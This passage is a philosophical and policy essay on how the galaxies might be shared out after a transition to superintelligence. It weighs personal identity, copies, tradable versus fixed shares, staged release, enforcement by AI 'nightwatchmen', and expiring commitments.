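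Bostrom still thinks it would be overconfident to give less than a 1% chance that some existing people will live a billion years. A 1% chance of living that long is worth ten million years in expectation, or 250,000 times the 40 years. He accepts that extra money soon loses its value to people today, since Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less. But advanced technology could turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and he sees no clear reason why these must sharply lose value too. He concludes that even on a person-affecting view, existing people may have an astronomically large stake in the settlement of space.

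This argument gives living people a very strong reason to avoid extinction, but a weaker reason to want galaxies of their own. Bostrom writes of "billions of subjective years", and a few minutes of the Sun's output would power several billion such years for everyone alive. People would need much more only if greatly enlarged minds were worth having, or if a life of 10⁴⁰ years were much better for them than one of 10⁹.

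Suppose one or both of these is true, and living people can make good use of everything. The energy that gives one woman 5 × 10⁴⁶ years could instead give 100 years each to 5 × 10⁴⁴ digital people. It could also support biological humans. Bostrom assumes that each star system could support a billion lives per century, which Newberry describes as extremely conservative in *How many lives does the future hold*. On that assumption, the woman's 240 billion stars could support 2.4 × 10²⁸ human lives over ten billion years.

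The more of the universe living people can use, the fewer new people will ever exist. In the extreme case, the universe would contain only the same 8.2 billion people forever, in larger, faster and more numerous forms.

Total utilitarians don't mind who lives a good year, so they need not object to the living using the whole universe, provided the living use resources as efficiently as newcomers would. The argument that a date of birth is arbitrary doesn't count against this either. If nobody is born after the transition, an equal share for everyone who ever lives is 2.4 galaxies each, and there is no one for the living to have priority over.

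But this future has other problems. Someone would have to stop 8.2 billion people from having children or creating new digital minds for as long as the stars last. Many of them would probably rather have a child than another trillion years, and it would be strange to forbid this for their own benefit. Bostrom also mentions the view that diversity is part of what makes a future good. Copies that spend a million years apart may become very different, but they would all have started from a small sample of the people who could have existed.

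### What the extra years are worth

Even someone who wants to live for a very long time may not value twice as many years twice as much. Bostrom observes in his 2026 paper that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He adds that they might refuse even if winning also brought $10,000 or one more year.

He represents this caution with a number, γ. If γ is 0, every year counts equally. The higher γ is, the less an extra year adds to a life that is already long. For a woman who would otherwise have had 40 years, the table shows what share of the gain from living 5 × 10⁴⁶ years she would already have after a billion years.

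| γ | Part of the gain she has after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| 0.26 | About 10⁻²⁸ |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | Over 99.99999% |

Bostrom takes 0.26 as a typical value of γ from health economics. If that value applied to lives of any length, a billion years would be almost worthless compared with what a galaxy could provide, and living people would lose a great deal by sharing. If γ were 2, they would lose practically nothing. The health economics estimates come from choices about ordinary human lifespans, so they are very weak evidence about lives of 10⁴⁶ years.

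### Whether the same person is still there

To hold a claim for a million years, a person would also have to last that long. Suppose a woman's memory holds 10¹⁵ bits and never grows. If she divided it equally among the years of a billion-year life, she would have a million bits for each year, about enough for the text of a novella. Over 5 × 10⁴⁶ years, she would have one bit for every 5 × 10³¹ years. To avoid forgetting nearly everything, she would have to keep enlarging her memory.

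In *Personal Identity* (1971), Parfit argues that most of what matters in survival comes in degrees, although identity is all or nothing. *Parfit on Identity and Continuity*, a set of lecture notes, explains his distinction between psychological connectedness and continuity. Two stages of a life are connected if they share memories, and continuous if a chain of overlapping memories links them. A woman of 80 may remember being 50, and at 50 she may have remembered being 20, though she no longer does. She is continuous with her 20-year-old self but only weakly connected to her. One of Parfit's examples is an immortal body whose personality slowly changes.

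Lewis thought that a person lasts only as long as their psychological connections do. He imagined that Methuselah, who lived for 969 years, lost all connection with his past after 137 years, so that the same body contained different people at different times. If Lewis is right, and 137 years is the limit for everyone, nobody alive at the transition will still exist 137 years later, even if all their bodies survive. The people in those bodies will be future people, with no priority over anyone else.

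Lewis chose 137 years only as an illustration, and better memories could extend the limit. His view is also controversial. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) rejects it and contrasts it with the standard psychological theory, which says that a future person can be you without any direct connection to you.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan takes the less drastic view that someone can survive the loss of these connections, but he thinks she has a weaker interest now in what happens to a future self who has little in common with her. If her interest halved every century, an endless life would matter to her now only as much as 144 years at full interest. If it halved every million years, an endless life would matter as much as 1.4 million years, and the Sun emits enough energy in a fiftieth of a second to sustain everyone alive for that long.

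Her interest would renew as she went on living, since in a million years she would care about the million years after that. But so would everyone else alive then, including people born long after the transition. Her interest at that point would not give her a greater claim than they had.

A defender of the living's prior claim could reply that ownership does not depend on memory, since a man of 80 still owns a house he has forgotten buying. This is a good reason not to take property from people who forget, but it does not settle how much anyone should receive at the transition. If the reason for giving a woman galaxies is that she risked her life in 2035, a successor in a million years who shares none of her memories or plans is in much the same position as an heir.

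Enlarging a mind raises the same doubt, perhaps sooner. A mind that used a star's entire output would differ more from a human brain in power use than the brain does from a single bacterium. Such a mind might remember having been a woman in 2035, but it would be hard to say that she was the one benefiting from the star.

### Whether a copy is a new person

Someone who wants a claim to last can argue that continuity makes a woman the same person a million years later, but the same continuity also links the original woman to every copy of her.

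Parfit discusses a case of this kind that David Wiggins devised. Surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body, and both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. If only one half had survived, most people would say that he had survived. "How could a double success be a failure?" Parfit asks. Yet the two people could live at opposite ends of the earth and might not recognise each other if they met, so it is hard to call them one person.

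Parfit concludes that the man's relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even though he is not identical to either. He compares someone who sees division as death to a man who thinks a drug that doubled his lifespan would kill him. The only difference is that after division the extra years run at the same time.

If this is right, a living woman has a reason to make copies, since their lives would be nearly as good for her as more years of her own life. But she could have reason to care about a copy even if it was not alive at the transition. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original.

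Lewis would count differently. *Personal Persistence and Post-Mortem Survival* describes his view that people are made up of stages at different times. On this view, someone who divides was two people all along, who shared their earlier stages. A woman who will make a trillion copies of herself would already be more than a trillion people at the transition. Nobody could work out how many people were alive then until the last of them had stopped copying. Lewis suggests counting stages instead of people, which would make her one claimant at the transition, however many copies she made later.

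Temporary copies are easier to classify. Parfit imagines dividing his mind during an exam so that each half can try a different calculation, then reuniting the halves to write out the better answer. He thinks both streams of thought would be his. Copies that soon merge again could likewise count as parts of one life, so they would not need their own shares.

### Splitting a share or adding new ones

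A simple rule for permanent copies is that they split the original's share. The alternative is to give each copy its own share. Suppose each living person starts with 24 million stars, and one woman makes copies that make further copies.

| Doublings | Number of her | Stars for each if they split her share | Total stars if each gets a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 24 million | 24 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | 23,400 | 25 billion |
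| 30 | 1.1 billion | 0.02 | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 47 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 0.0000002 | More than the reachable universe contains |

If each copy gets a share, 47 doublings give her and her copies a claim to the entire reachable universe. At one doubling a day, this takes less than seven weeks. Everyone else would have to copy themselves just as fast to avoid losing out, and nothing would remain for new people. Counting only copies made before a cutoff date would not solve the problem, because anyone who could upload early would rush to make copies before it.

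The incentive is weaker if the total is fixed and copies have equal claims to it. Suppose she and a neighbour have 50 units each. If she makes nine copies, there are eleven claimants with about nine units each, so she and her copies have 91 units between them, while the neighbour has nine. Her own share falls from 50 units to nine, so she gains only if she agrees with Parfit that her copies' lives matter almost as much as her own. But even if very few people care about their copies in this way, they and their copies could soon outnumber everyone else.

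Splitting a person's share among her and her copies removes the reward for copying, because copying never increases the total they hold. It also resolves the worry that treating copies as one claimant becomes unfair once they have led separate lives, because each copy receives its part when it is created and owns it independently.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that people would accept similar limits on themselves. If humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably restrict how often people did so. Parents might need a permit or a bond large enough to support the child. Splitting works like the bond because whoever makes the copy pays for it.

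A splitting rule does not stop her from making copies who have too little to live on. Her 24 million stars could power about 5 × 10³² minds at 20 watts each, but if her copies doubled every day, she would reach that number in less than four months. The rule would therefore also need to set a minimum share that each copy must be guaranteed before anyone may create it.

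## Whether to fix permanent shares at the transition

Some proposals would permanently fix everyone's share of the universe at the transition. The main example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) covered on 9 July. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and their four co-authors offer it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and discuss the galaxies in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance.

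### Who gets what under AI 2040

According to a commenter on *In Defense of ASI Socialism*, the plan gives everyone an equal slice of the reachable universe, which they can sell. The commenter's extremely rough estimate of a slice is one star in the Milky Way, one galaxy, and an Earth-sized piece of a Dyson swarm (a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun). By Ord's count of galaxies, each person would get more stars than that. However, an equal share of the Sun's output would be only about a quarter of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

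According to a critic of the epilogue on the online forum LessWrong, the supplement suggests a waiting period before people may sell their claims, though it calls even that somewhat paternalistic. It also suggests handing out the universe in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. The critic says that in the epilogue, rich people buy other people's galaxies with assets on Earth, so wealth from before the transition becomes permanent ownership of space.

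The epilogue also mentions a plan to give 10% of resources, or 2 billion galaxies, to people who behaved altruistically. If one living person in a hundred qualified, each would receive about 24 galaxies, ten times an ordinary share. The critic expects people to game any such reward, and a great many would try to game one this large.

People and AI systems that do not exist yet get legal protection. Commenters on *AI 2040* describe rules against slavery and torture, and note that, according to the supplement, advanced AI will probably be needed to define either term precisely. One of the project's members says in the same discussion that people should reward AI systems for cooperating, including those that already share human aims, but that more research is needed on how to do it. A ban on torture would matter a great deal to a digital mind created in 2100, but it would not give that mind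 a share of the universe.

A co-author of the plan told a commenter that the epilogue sketches what a solution might look like, and that in practice people should mostly hand such questions to AI systems competent in philosophy. He conceded that building such systems may be very difficult. The critic answers that policymakers read these documents, and that publishing a picture of permanent inequality makes such inequality easier for them to accept.

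### Whether anyone would honour a claim to a galaxy

All of this assumes that property rights outlast the transition, which Simon Lermen denies in *On owning galaxies*. *Dos Capital*, a reply to Dwarkesh Patel and Philip Trammell's essay on who will own capital once machines replace workers, raises similar doubts. It argues that private property is not safe over long periods even on Earth, so there is little reason to expect others to respect it forever and across galaxies. It adds that if the law lets AI systems own capital, they will end up with all of it, because they would earn the best returns.

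Scott Alexander, replying to Lermen, defends the possibility that property survives. If AI systems turn out not to share human aims, he says, nobody gets anything. If companies align the systems with the good of humanity as a whole, the systems might redistribute all wealth, but he thinks such alignment would be very hard and that companies have no reason to try it. He thinks the systems may instead follow a specification that tells them to serve their users, obey national law and defer to a corporate board, which would probably come to include the government. A company might give the same instructions to an AI that does the job of a good remote worker, and he expects little time to rethink them before that AI becomes a superintelligence. Officials would then ask obedient superintelligences for advice, and new institutions would grow out of the old ones.

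This reply suits a fast transition much better than the slow one in AI 2040, which Alexander helped write. In that scenario, AI development pauses for years at the level of top human experts while people debate which values the next systems should have. Galaxies could still become private property, but only if people decided they should.

A claim to a distant galaxy must also last until someone reaches it. A property system with a 1% chance of collapsing each century would be far more stable than most governments have been, and it would last about 10,000 years on average. But its chance of surviving the 2.5 million years that a probe needs to reach Andromeda would be about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Distant claims are therefore worthless without nearly perfect enforcement, which is why the supplement suggests putting an AI nightwatchman on every probe.

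### Four ways to hand out the galaxies

If enforcement worked, the method of division would matter a great deal:

| Design | What a living person gets | What someone born later gets |
|---|---|---|
| Shares by present wealth | 4.4 million stars for each dollar they own | Whatever the owners give, leave or sell |
| Equal shares that people can sell | 2.4 galaxies, or the price of them | Whatever the owners give, leave or sell |
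| Equal shares that nobody can transfer | 2.4 galaxies | A home in somebody else's galaxy, at the owner's pleasure |
| Release in stages | 0.24 galaxies at first, then part of each later release | Part of each release after their birth |

There is little reason to divide the universe by present wealth, except that doing so suits powerful people. According to the figures in *If the stars were given out today*, someone with the world's average wealth of about $60,000 would get 2.6 galaxies, and someone with no savings would get none. The critic accepts the supplement's claim that massive redistribution is politically unrealistic. But nobody owns the galaxies yet, so sharing them equally would not take from the rich anything they already own.

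If people can sell equal shares, the result depends on the price. One online estimate is that an average galaxy would fetch the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today. The upper figure comes from valuing all 20 billion galaxies together at about $500 trillion, as much as everything people now own, and the lower figure from valuing them at 1% of that. A living person's 2.4 galaxies would therefore sell for $600 to $60,000, and at the lower price someone with $1 billion could buy four million galaxies. The estimate is explicitly tentative, and a market in which almost everyone on Earth is a potential seller would be hard to predict.

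A commenter on AI 2040 doubts that there is enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. This seems right at $25,000 a galaxy, because spending all of the world's $260 trillion of investable assets would buy only about half of the galaxies. At $250 a galaxy, 2% of those assets would be enough to buy all of them.

The critic compares tradable shares to the privatisation of Russian industry in the 1990s. Ordinary Russians received shares in state companies, mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade saw control pass to a few owners. The comparison is a fair warning about people selling something before they know what it is worth. But control also became concentrated because the government pledged large stakes in oil and metals companies to a few banks for loans that it never repaid.

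Russians were also selling during an economic collapse. In *Introducing Plan A*, by contrast, Alexander describes a citizen's dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. AI 2040 predicts that the average person's real wealth will grow about 200-fold during the 2030s. If the price of galaxies kept pace, 2.4 of them would sell for between $120,000 and $12 million, or four weeks to seven and a half years of the 2035 dividend. Few people would need the money badly enough to sell at the bottom of that range. A waiting period would help those who were still tempted.

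Trade could benefit people born later. If someone whose wants can be fully met sold a galaxy to someone who wanted to fill it with happy people, both would be better off, and so would everyone who came to live there. But the buyer might just as easily want galaxies only to own them, and leave them empty.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives a reason to prefer many owners to a few. A moral public good is something that many people value no matter who provides it, such as the end of a cruel practice. Suppose a million people own one galaxy each. Each person gets 1,000 units of value from using their own galaxy selfishly, and one unit from every galaxy devoted to a shared moral cause, including their own. Acting alone, everyone chooses the selfish use and gets 1,000 units. If they all sign a contract to support the cause, everyone gets a million. A single owner of all the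 galaxies would have nobody to contract with, and would use them selfishly because each galaxy would yield 1,000 units that way and only one if devoted to the cause.

### Shares that nobody can sell

The critic would keep ownership equal by forbidding people to transfer their shares in any way, including using them as collateral or leasing them for a thousand years. American law already bars people from selling their organs or signing away their Social Security benefits, and it allows trusts that prevent a beneficiary from selling the income before it arrives. The critic admits that the ban would block some trades that both sides wanted, but compares it to the rule that nobody may sell themselves into slavery.

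The ban on sales would be hard to draft. If a woman may mine her galaxy and sell the output, she can promise all the output to one buyer for the next billion years, which amounts to selling the galaxy. If she may not sell the output, she has few uses for a galaxy she will never visit.

A strict ban on transfers would be worse for people born later, because nobody could give them a share. Even if everyone alive at the transition wanted to leave 99.99% of the universe to future people, the ban would prevent it. People born later could live in an owner's galaxy as guests, but they could never own any of it. Allowing gifts would solve this but reopen the loophole, because a rich buyer could secretly reward the giver. Alternatively, shares could return to a common pool when their owners died, but that might take a very long time if nobody ages.

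### Release in stages

Staged release is the only one of the four designs that reserves anything for people who do not exist yet. Waiting a thousand years to release the third tenth would put only about 3,000 galaxies out of reach. But if each release date were ten times as far off as the one before, the last tenth would not be released for ten billion years, and by then most of the galaxies would be unreachable from here, so caretakers would have to settle them long before anyone owned them.

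People alive at the start would still do far better than everyone else. Suppose the population is 8.2 billion now, 100 billion in a century and 10 trillion in a millennium, and each release is divided equally among the people then alive. The first release gives each person 24 billion stars, the second 2 billion, and the third 20 million. Somebody alive from the start collects all three shares, while somebody born 500 years in gets only the last, which is less than a thousandth as much. Excluding people who had already received a share would hardly change this, because the first release is so much larger per person than the third.

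The critic would allocate only what lies within 1,000 light years now and leave each further shell of 1,000 light years to a later competition or civic process. The first shell contains very roughly ten million stars, so each living person would get about a thousandth of a star. By coincidence, this is close to the 0.002 stars that each person would receive if 10²⁴ people shared the whole endowment equally. Some later shells would be worth little because the space between the Milky Way and Andromeda is mostly empty.

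Allocating stars in several rounds lets people correct their mistakes, which they can't do with a single permanent allocation. But the winners of early rounds could use their stars to gain an advantage in later ones, by enlarging their minds, copying themselves to outvote newcomers, or rewriting the rules of the competition. The critic recognises that people who augment themselves would have an advantage and wants some adjustment to keep later rounds fair, but does not specify one.

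### Being born on someone else's property

Under any permanent division, most future people will be born in places that belong to someone else, so the owners' values matter to them at least as much as the number of stars. One commenter on AI 2040 doubts that it is wise to give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replies that people used to fight wars over religion, and that agreeing to tolerate each other has worked better than most other bargains. The second commenter would be surprised if dogmatic settlers kept the same beliefs for more than a few thousand years.

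That prediction is based on a past in which children argued with their parents and parents eventually died. A third participant points out that a believer could tell an AI assistant to keep them faithful, and that others might do the same to prove their own loyalty. A good enough assistant might preserve a set of beliefs for as long as the stars last.

Governments could pose the same problem on a larger scale. If countries received shares in proportion to population, China would get about 17% of the endowment, or 3.4 billion galaxies. According to another forum post, this could give a dictator power over as many as 10⁵² future people. Giving the shares to individuals would reduce that danger, as long as their governments could not take the shares away.

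The defenders of live-and-let-live suggest a right to leave. This would protect people within a solar system much better than people in a distant galaxy, who would face a journey of millions of years. Anyone who left would also need somewhere to go. If the living had divided up every galaxy at the transition, a refugee could only move from one owner's property to another's, which is a good reason to keep some places unowned.

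### How bad a rich underclass would be

The critic objects that a person with one galaxy would live only about a thousandth as long as a person with 1,000 galaxies, because of how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade when AI arrived. The critic also doubts that wealth ends poverty. People in wealthy countries rarely starve now, but some still die because they can't get medicine or housing.

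The comparison with poverty seems strained on this scale. The owner of one galaxy would have enough energy to outlast matter, and she would not lack medicine. She has more reason to fear a neighbour with 1,000 galaxies than poverty. One reader of the critique argues that beyond a certain point inequality leads to more inequality, because the rich use their wealth to take more, often legally, by paying for laws that favour them.

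Alexander is more hopeful about politics. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he suggests that voters who tolerate great fortunes today, when capitalism still drives growth, may be less tolerant of immortal plutocrats with nothing to do. If taxes kept the return on wealth below the economy's growth rate, everyone would eventually be equal, and he thinks this outcome is fairly likely. For example, if fortunes grew by 2% a year after tax and the economy grew by 3%, a fortune's share of the economy would halve about every 71 years.

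This works while the economy is growing. Once people have claimed all the galaxies and invented everything they can, growth may end, and a tax would then have to take stars from their owners. The tax could be low, though: 1% a century would halve a holding in about 6,900 years, before counting whatever the owner received back, and the proceeds could provide a share for each newcomer. Forethought suggests that the AI nightwatchmen on its probes might collect taxes to pay for public goods, so the AIs that protect property could also redistribute it. Permanent shares would rule this out if "permanent" meant that nobody could ever tax them.

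### What people do before the deadline

If everyone keeps whatever they hold when superintelligence arrives, they have a reason to grab as much as possible beforehand. The critic expects people to make reckless bets, cut corners and resist any safety measure that might delay their gains. The critic thinks the rush has already begun, as shown by online jokes about having a few years left to escape the permanent underclass.

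Those jokes are weak evidence of a general scramble. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander writes that the worry spreads not among the poor but among well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear they won't be rich enough. He thinks extinction and plenty for everyone are both far more likely than a few oligarchs taking everything. But people in Silicon Valley are building the technology, so their anxieties could do more damage than most people's.

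Defenders of early claims can also appeal to incentives. Suppose a company can launch superintelligence now with a 20% risk of killing everyone, or wait until the risk is 5%. If the winner of the race gets 1,000 galaxies, the head of the company expects 800 from launching now, and little or nothing if she waits and a rival launches first. If she gets 2.4 galaxies whoever wins, she expects 1.9 from launching now and 2.3 if everyone waits. An early promise of equal shares therefore gives her, and everyone else alive, a reason to support caution.

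Fixing permanent shares could also prevent fighting. *How to make the future better* suggests that whoever first seized the solar system's resources might gain a billionfold increase in energy, and rivals who foresee this have a reason to strike first. They have less reason if they trust that their shares are safe. The supplement appears to agree, warning that people who expect a division by bargaining power will spend the crucial years competing for advantage instead of working together to reduce the risk.

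There is also a case for settling the matter before anyone knows who will be powerful. A commenter on *In Defense of ASI Socialism* argues that once people have invented everything, unequal rewards will no longer encourage invention. The commenter thinks a more equal system is unlikely to emerge after superintelligence, so people should set it up beforehand, though they admit the argument has gaps.

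The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The incentive to grab comes from the link between wealth before the transition and galaxies after it, and equal shares would break that link however early people agreed on them. Letting people sell their shares freely would partly restore it, because whoever had the most money could buy the most galaxies. A promise of equal shares with a long ban on sales would keep most of the incentive for caution. The promise would also work if it covered only a small part of the universe, because the head of the company would still prefer a 95% chance of 24 million stars to an 80% chance. One commenter on AI 2040 wonders what proportion of the universe it would take to win the support of people alive today, and would be surprised if it took all of it.

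### Commitments that expire

Forethought proposes "explicitly temporary commitments" as a way for people to keep their options open. Such a commitment ends on a date set in advance unless people renew it. For example, people alive at the transition might agree to share the solar system's energy equally for a hundred years and claim nothing beyond it. Everyone alive after the hundred years, including people and digital minds who had not existed at the start, would then decide what to do next.

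A temporary arrangement would give living people security while the danger was greatest, without giving them the universe. Time limits work better for restrictions than for grants. A ban on launching probes can end after a century with the loss of only about 300 galaxies, but a hundred-year licence to settle galaxies would be permanent in practice, because nobody could call back a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light.

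If an agreement about space expired before people had agreed on a replacement, the race it had prevented might begin immediately. Alexander notes that the New START treaty on nuclear weapons lapsed in 2026, after Russia and America had fallen out over Ukraine. A safer charter would keep the ban on launches in force until people agreed on a replacement, though anyone who liked the ban could then prolong it by refusing to agree.

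Forethought applies the idea to its own nightwatchmen. It admits that putting one on every probe would lock in whatever rules they enforced, and that a single fault in identical machines could endanger every colony. It would therefore let legitimate authorities update the rules, for instance after a universal vote. The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star and the galaxies had drifted too far apart for anyone in one to harm anyone in another. Most people who ever live might be born after then, when the nightwatchmen would no longer watch them or protect them from a cruel neighbour in their own galaxy.

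The value of an expiry date depends on who votes when it arrives. If only the original signatories could vote, and none of them ever died, they could keep renewing a hundred-year agreement indefinitely. A charter could require approval from a majority of those born since the last vote. But whoever had created the most minds in that time, and shaped what they wanted, might then control the result.
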